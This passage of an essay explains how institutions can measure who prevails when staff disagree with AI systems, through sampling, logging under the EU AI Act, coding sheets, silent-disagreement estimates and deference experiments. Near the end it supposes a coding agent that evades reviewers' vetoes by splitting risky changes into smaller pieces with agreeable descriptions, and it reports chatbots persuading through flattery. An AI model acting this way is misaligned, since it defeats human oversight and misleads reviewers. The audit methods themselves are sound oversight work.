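|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 3,000 | 30 |
| New claims | 15,000 | 10% | 1,500 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Fraud inquiries | 5,000 | 34% | 1,700 | 1,100 | 374 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4% | 4,000 | 5,900 | 584 |

Screening these 5,900 decisions gives about the same 5-point margin for the whole office as 9,600 drawn without grouping, a saving of almost 40 percent. The auditor has to weight the results, because the sample deliberately contains too many fraud inquiries. Suppose caseworkers prevail in 80 percent of disputes over renewals, 60 percent of those over new claims and 40 percent of those over fraud. Renewals account for 20 percent of all disputes in the office, new claims for 37.5 percent and fraud inquiries for 42.5 percent, so the overall share is

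0.2 × 80 + 0.375 × 60 + 0.425 × 40 = 55.5 percent

A raw count of the 584 disagreements would give 48 percent and wrongly suggest that the AI system usually prevailed. The figure for renewals alone is also rough, with a margin of about 18 points either way, because it is based on only 30 disputes. An auditor who wants a precise figure for each group, as Dahl did for each issue-area, has to screen far more renewals or accept a wider margin for them.

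The formula also assumes that the disagreements are independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. In the antibiotic study, the 95 percent interval for agreement ran from 79 to 93 percent by the simple method, and from 75 to 95 percent after an adjustment for clusters of related cases. To estimate the loss of precision, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of disagreements per person and r is the correlation between them. If 385 disagreements come from 20 of an agency's several hundred caseworkers, about 19 each, and r is 0.05, the divisor is 1.9, and the sample is only as precise as about 200 independent disagreements. Adding more caseworkers would improve precision much more than adding more disagreements from the same 20.

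Cases without a recorded disagreement need their own sample. If the auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds no unrecorded disagreement, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all such cases contain one. The invented office has 96,000 of these cases, and 1 percent of them is 960, so there could still be almost a quarter as many unrecorded disagreements as recorded ones.

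### What the logs must hold

The EU AI Act will require some of the necessary records. Under *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace how they functioned and monitor them for risks. *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to interpret the output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard it in any particular case.

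The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

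These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028. Working in a listed field does not automatically make a system high-risk, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Many coding agents will probably fall outside these rules.

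Even when the duties apply, a compliant log may be useless for studying disagreements. Article 12 requires a record of who verified the results only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily traits, not for systems that advise on benefits or loans. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the wording of the logging rule and still fail to support oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reaches a similar conclusion, because ordinary logs cover inputs, outputs and errors but omit who had authority at each point and who was responsible for the final decision.

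For an audit of disagreements, the log should hold at least:

- the case, its subject and the version of the AI system;
- the person's own view before seeing the output, at least in a random subset of cases;
- what the AI system recommended or did, and when the person saw it;
- every later change, with its time and who or what made it;
- the final decision, who was responsible for it and whether they were free to reject the advice;
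- any reason the person gave, and any later appeal or reversal.

It is better to record first views in only a subset of cases, because recording them in every case would slow the work and might change how people decide. The fourth item should distinguish between three actions that *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking compliance with the Act, treats as separate abilities. A person can disregard a recommendation, override it with another decision, or reverse something the system has already done. A reversal may come too late for the person affected, so it should not count as the same kind of success as an override.

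The log also has to be kept intact. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records that link a coding agent's sessions to the change they produced. Both work for the software company JFrog, and they describe a design without reporting its use. A signature reveals later editing, but it does not prove that the record was complete or true, or prevent its deletion. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner but makes reviewers optional. In their example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person, so an auditor should not treat that review as an independent check.

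Because of the six-month minimum, an auditor who arrives in December may find that the office has lawfully deleted everything from before June. This can be avoided by drawing the sample every month or quarter and preserving the chosen files.

### Who picks the cases

Institutions and vendors have an interest in which cases an auditor sees. Anthropic compared manual approval with its automated check by examining sessions that its own safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data with it. At the level of damage to live systems, 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the sessions that used the automated check. The difference may be real, but flagged sessions are not typical, and they were chosen by a company promoting the product.

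Inside an institution, the team that runs the AI system should supply the list of decisions but not draw the sample. An audit office can first fix the list, the groups and the number of cases in each, then start its random-number generator from a number nobody could have picked in advance, such as the next public lottery result. If a file is missing, the auditor should report it as missing and not replace it with an easier one. Patient groups, claimants' advisers or unions can collect the cases that affected people consider important. People can hardly nominate a case if they don't know that an AI system was involved. Article 26 should help, since it will require deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

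Giving auditors more access to records makes it harder to protect privacy. Anthropic could not read the conversations behind its figures because of privacy limits, so it relied on Claude to classify them. An internal auditor can open the files, but they may contain medical or financial details, and the logs also identify staff. One firm described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) set up its logging in about 32 hours of work, but the system tracked the customer organization, not the individual overseer. Adding individuals would have meant redesigning the logs and might have conflicted with data privacy. Yet *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts a named reviewer with defined authority as basic evidence of oversight.

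Giving each staff member a stable code is a workable compromise. The auditor can see that 19 disputes came from one caseworker without learning who it was, and someone outside the caseworker's chain of command keeps the key linking codes to names. Managers should receive results only for groups large enough to conceal individuals. If managers can look up who overrides the AI system most often, caseworkers may stop overriding it, and the next audit will find fewer disagreements for that reason alone.

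## Scoring who prevails between people and AI systems

An institution may want to audit its disagreements to manage its own staff and software, but some researchers want similar measures for whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and judgment. If AI systems gradually take over that work, institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no AI system seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect this, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make.

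*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Even a skeptic could use the proposed measure, but someone has to decide when an AI system has "primarily" made a decision. If the system drafts a plan to close a factory and the board changes the date before approving it, both have taken part. Dahl recorded the separate steps of a decision and scored those.

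### The coding sheet

For each sampled case, a coder answers six questions. The answers below are for an invented claim for housing benefit.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who framed the options? | The AI system, which listed "refuse" and "ask for more documents" |
| Who made the first proposal? | The AI system, which recommended refusal |
| Who objected? | The caseworker, before the letter went out |
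| What did the office adopt? | The caseworker's own proposal, to pay in full |
| Who could have reversed it? | A supervisor, within 30 days |
| Whose wishes was the AI system carrying out? | The agency's, because managers had set it to recommend refusal when payslips were missing |

The coder credits the caseworker with a veto and a successful initiation, and counts the AI system's proposal as a defeat. If the caseworker had chosen "ask for more documents", the coder would still record a win for the person, but one within limits the AI system had set. Options that never appear on the screen are a small-scale version of the nondecisions that Dahl's critics wrote about.

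The question about reversal is whether someone could have reversed the decision in practice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, treats human review as weak evidence of control unless the reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. A supervisor who has the formal right to reopen any file but has 400 files a day should not count as able to reverse the decisions.

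To answer the last question, coders distinguish between the developer that built the AI system, the operator that deployed it, and the user who gives it instructions. In the example, the caseworker was really disagreeing with the agency's managers. If the caseworker had lost, some people would have prevailed over others through software, and reporting this as a loss for people in general would be misleading. Coders also need an answer to use when they can't trace the recommendation to anyone's instructions. Those cases deserve special attention, but others also bear on gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could drift even while every AI system follows its instructions.

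### Four measures

The completed sheets yield four separate measures:

1. the share of adopted proposals that people began;
2. the share of disagreements that people won;
3. the share of the AI system's proposals that people vetoed;
4. the share of decisions that someone later reversed, listed by who had prevailed at first.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions. People make the first proposal in 200 of them, and the AI system raises no objection. The AI system makes the first proposal in the other 800, and people object to 100 of these. They stop 70 and adopt their own proposals instead. People began 270 of the 1,000 adopted proposals (27 percent), won 70 of the 100 disagreements (70 percent) and vetoed 70 of the AI system's 800 proposals (about 9 percent). All three figures are correct, but each could give a very different impression of the office if reported alone.

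Later reversals can also change the result. If supervisors overturn 35 of the 70 decisions that people won, only half of those wins last. Compromises need their own category, because a coder who has to name a winner will probably score similar cases differently.

### Finding disagreements that nobody recorded

The 70 percent leaves out everyone who disagreed but said nothing. To find these cases, the office can choose a random subset of decisions and hide the AI system's recommendation until the person has entered a judgment. The person then sees the recommendation and decides as usual. The office counts an unrecorded disagreement when the first judgment differed from the recommendation but the person accepted the recommendation without objecting. The AI system should not receive the person's first judgment. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that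 a clinician's preliminary diagnosis can lead a model to a wrong answer, and suggests documenting both judgments before either side sees the other's.

People must be able to answer "undecided". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants difficult questions about details in films. In their first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, while those who could consult an AI system declined 6 percent of the time, although its advice was usually wrong. A person who starts out undecided and follows the recommendation hasn't lost a disagreement, but the AI system's recommendation still settled the case, so the coder should count such cases separately.

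First judgments may affect the work, so the office collects them only in a subset. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians who got the AI system's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who got it as a second opinion scored 82 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the first group did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Another method is to hide the AI system's output completely in some cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 physicians in Spain conduct 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI system's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent if they could not. These are estimates of p1 and p2 in Dahl's formula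 for power, which gives

M = 0.558 − 0.388 = 0.17

The gap was not statistically conclusive in this small study, but it illustrates how often people can agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake without it. Hiding the AI's output makes it possible to measure the average effect of the advice. Recording people's judgments before they see the output also identifies the particular cases in which someone gave way.

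### A worked example

In the office's 1,000 decisions, there were 100 recorded disagreements, and people won 70. Suppose the office had asked for first judgments in a random 300 of the decisions. Of these, 30 contained a recorded disagreement and 270 did not. In 45 of the 270, the person had first favored something else and then silently accepted the recommendation. That is one in six, which implies about 150 such cases among all 900 decisions without a recorded disagreement. People therefore won

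70 / (100 + 150) = 28 percent

The log suggested that people usually prevailed, but they actually gave way in almost three-quarters of disagreements.

The 100 and the 70 are complete counts for these decisions, so only the estimate of 150 has sampling error. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating an interval for a share, gives a 95 percent interval of 12.7 to 21.6 percent for 45 cases in 270. That puts the number of silent cases in the whole office between 114 and 194, and the share of wins between 24 and 33 percent. With a subset a fifth as large, the interval for the share of wins would be about 20 to 39 percent.

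First judgments could also make people more stubborn by committing them to an answer. There is no sign of this here, since 10 percent of decisions in the subset had a recorded disagreement, the same as in the rest of the office.

Another problem is that people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI system. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave their first diagnoses three months before the second round, so some might have answered differently even without advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) allowed for such changes by estimating how often people switch by chance. For a question with two possible answers, they set this probability at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence. Someone who is 80 percent confident would switch by chance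 10 percent of the time, and someone with no confidence would do so half the time.

An office could directly measure how often people would move to the AI system's position anyway by asking another random group for two judgments without showing them the recommendation. If this happened in 4 percent of the 900 decisions, 36 of the 150 silent cases would not count as deference. Removing them would leave 214 disagreements, of which people won 70, or 33 percent.

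Two coders should also score the same cases independently, preferably without knowing which position was the AI system's. Suppose they score 100 disagreements. They agree that people prevailed in 24 and the AI system in 66, and they differ on ten, five in each direction. They agree on 90 percent of cases, but some of that is luck. Each coder credited people with 29 wins and the AI system with 71, so two coders who assigned wins at random in those proportions would agree on 0.29² + 0.71², or 59 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

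κ = (0.90 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.76 is respectable, but the people's share could still be from 24 to 34 percent, depending on how the ten disputed cases are settled. A third coder can settle them, as in the Spanish study, where three physicians judged each diagnosis and the majority decided. The office should calculate kappa for every question on the sheet, because coders will probably agree less often on who framed the options than on what the office adopted.

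### When it is sensible to give way

A low share of wins for people is not necessarily bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A person who gives way to an AI system's correct diagnosis loses the disagreement, but the patient is better off.

In the ear study, the three professors of otology accepted the AI system's diagnosis in 66 percent of disagreements, and the five senior residents did so in 84 percent. The professors thus prevailed in about twice as large a share of their disagreements, but they were less accurate. With the system's advice, their diagnoses were correct 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 93.8 percent for the residents and 95 percent for the AI system alone.

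*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 41,000 judgments on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. People and AI systems disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI system's opposing answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. These figures imply that people kept their own answer in about 71 percent of disagreements.

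Berger and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI system's answer, settled each disagreement. By their figures, the first person's answer would prevail in only about 36 percent of disagreements, but overall accuracy would be about 4.5 percentage points higher. A person would still make every contested decision. This arrangement would also record every disagreement, because nobody would see the AI system's answer before giving their own.

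Frequent overrides can even be a sign of poor judgment. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode the AI system in 30.5 percent of trials, and its advice had been correct in more than two-thirds of those trials. But some people's overrides are worth protecting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had.

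The coding sheet should therefore have a separate column for who was right, to be filled in later when evidence is available, with "unknown" and "no correct answer" among the choices. A biopsy can show whether a growth is cancerous, but no test can show whether a family in debt deserves an emergency grant before a family with a sick child, because the answer depends partly on values. In such cases, an AI system's record of accuracy elsewhere is not a good reason for people to defer to it.

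### Experiments on deference

Several recent experiments tested what people do when AI advice is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer.

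| Experiment | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people in three experiments | In the first, 46% correct unaided, 71% when the chatbot was right, 32% when it was wrong |
| *Automation Bias* | 44 physicians | Diagnostic score 14.0 points lower with flawed advice (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | 123 students | Chatbot won over 79% on the last question, against about 40% expected by chance |
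| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 people in five experiments | In the first two, "I don't know" fell from 36% and 44% to 6% and 3% |

Shaw and Nave report a Cohen's h of 0.81 for the gap between correct and faulty advice. Cohen's h measures the distance between two percentages, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8 percent of the time, but that figure overstates deference because the wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, and unaided participants got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent better measures the chatbot's effect.

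None of these percentages would reliably predict what happens in a real office. Jones and colleagues chose a last question that each student was unsure about, and told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI system would get wrong. The experiments are more useful for learning what makes people defer. When Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told people immediately whether they were right, participants rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, up from 20 percent.

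Jones and colleagues also found that students who got feedback followed a chatbot with a good record 67 percent of the time and one with a bad record 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so students did not learn to distrust the bad one. Many caseworkers never find out whether a refusal was a mistake, so they are more like the students without feedback. Even students who noticed that the chatbot was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

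People don't always defer more to AI systems than to other people. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed chatbots 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time. But in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checking an earlier reading were about twice as likely to overturn an incorrect opinion from an AI system as one from a colleague. They routinely check other people's readings, which may have made them less deferential.

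### Ceding judgment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked outside the laboratory for people ceding judgment to AI. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

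They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over decisions that depend on their values. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

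These are rates of risk, because we can rarely tell from a transcript what the user would have decided alone. To measure actual harm, the researchers looked for signs such as users regretting a message they had sent. They found that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations (95 percent interval, 0.016 to 0.021 percent). The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Deference is not always harmful, and Sharma and colleagues note that people sometimes reasonably choose to let someone else decide.

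The study can't be used to calculate what share of disagreements each side won, because nobody recorded the users' views beforehand. But it gives a reason not to use customer satisfaction as a substitute. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

The researchers also compared the AI classifications with human labels, and more than 95 percent were within one level of the human rating. On a four-level scale, agreement within one level is a looser test than exact agreement, so an audit that uses AI coders should report both.

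### How the score can mislead

Staff may object only when they expect to win. Suppose that in the year after the worked example, caseworkers again privately disagree with 250 recommendations, but they have learned which objections their supervisors will support. They object to 40 and win 38. The recorded share of objections they win rises from 70 to 95 percent, while the share of all disagreements they win falls from 28 to 15 percent. The New Haven mayor who proposes only what the bank will accept presents the same problem. The office can detect this selective objecting by reporting how often people who disagree say so, which in this example fell from 40 to 16 percent.

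AI systems can adapt too. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on its reviewers' past decisions, and the share of proposals they veto falls from 20 to 5 percent. The reviewers have gained influence that no longer appears as vetoes if the agent has stopped proposing risky changes, but they have lost influence if it makes the same changes in smaller pieces with more agreeable descriptions. The second possibility is realistic, since Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. To find out which happened, the company can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and have reviewers compare the code without seeing the descriptions. A change in the code would be evidence of an anticipated reaction, and auditors should credit it to the reviewers.

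A simple count, like Dahl's, gives every success equal weight, so many trivial wins can hide a few large losses. If caseworkers win 95 disputes over $20 travel claims and lose five over whether to cut off $10,000 a year in support, they have won 95 percent of the disputes but less than 4 percent of the money at stake. Reporting results separately by stakes shows this difference without requiring anyone to choose weights. When there are only a few losses, the auditor should describe each one, because so few cases don't give a useful percentage.

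Targets create a different problem. If managers require caseworkers to override at least 10 percent of recommendations, caseworkers can meet the quota by changing a few words or rejecting minor suggestions at the end of the month. Even sincere efforts to override more often may not help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared different ways of presenting AI advice. With one, people overrode 44 percent of incorrect advice and 32 percent of correct advice. With another, they overrode 35 percent and 23 percent. People were more willing to override with the first presentation, but no better at recognizing mistakes. An auditor can look for token overrides by checking whether overrides cluster near deadlines, involve unusually low stakes or get reversed a few days later.

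### Whether to publish a single score

There are good reasons not to publish a single score. The office in the worked example could truthfully report that people won 70 percent of disagreements or 28 percent, depending on the measure. It could also report that people began 27 percent of adopted proposals, or that they vetoed 9 percent of the AI system's proposals. Combining these figures into an index would require weights that nobody can justify, and the index could stay the same while people gained influence over minor matters and lost it over major ones. Managers would also be tempted to turn a published score into a target.

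One argument for a single score is that an institution or its software supplier, given a page of measures, will quote the most flattering one. Here that is the 70 percent, and most readers will not work out why it is misleading. Another is that a gradual loss of influence is easier to notice in one figure that auditors calculate the same way each year than in a dozen that move in different directions. Kulveit and colleagues want early warnings, and a warning that only specialists can read is not much use to voters or legislators.

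On balance, a headline figure is worth publishing if it includes silent disagreements and covers only high-stakes decisions. It should be one of the four measures, preferably the share of disagreements that people won, rather than an index. The auditor should give its confidence interval and break it down by field, and managers should not use it to judge staff. The auditor should also publish how often people were right when they held out and when they gave way, because if a hospital's doctors learned to accept good advice, the headline figure would fall even though patients did better.
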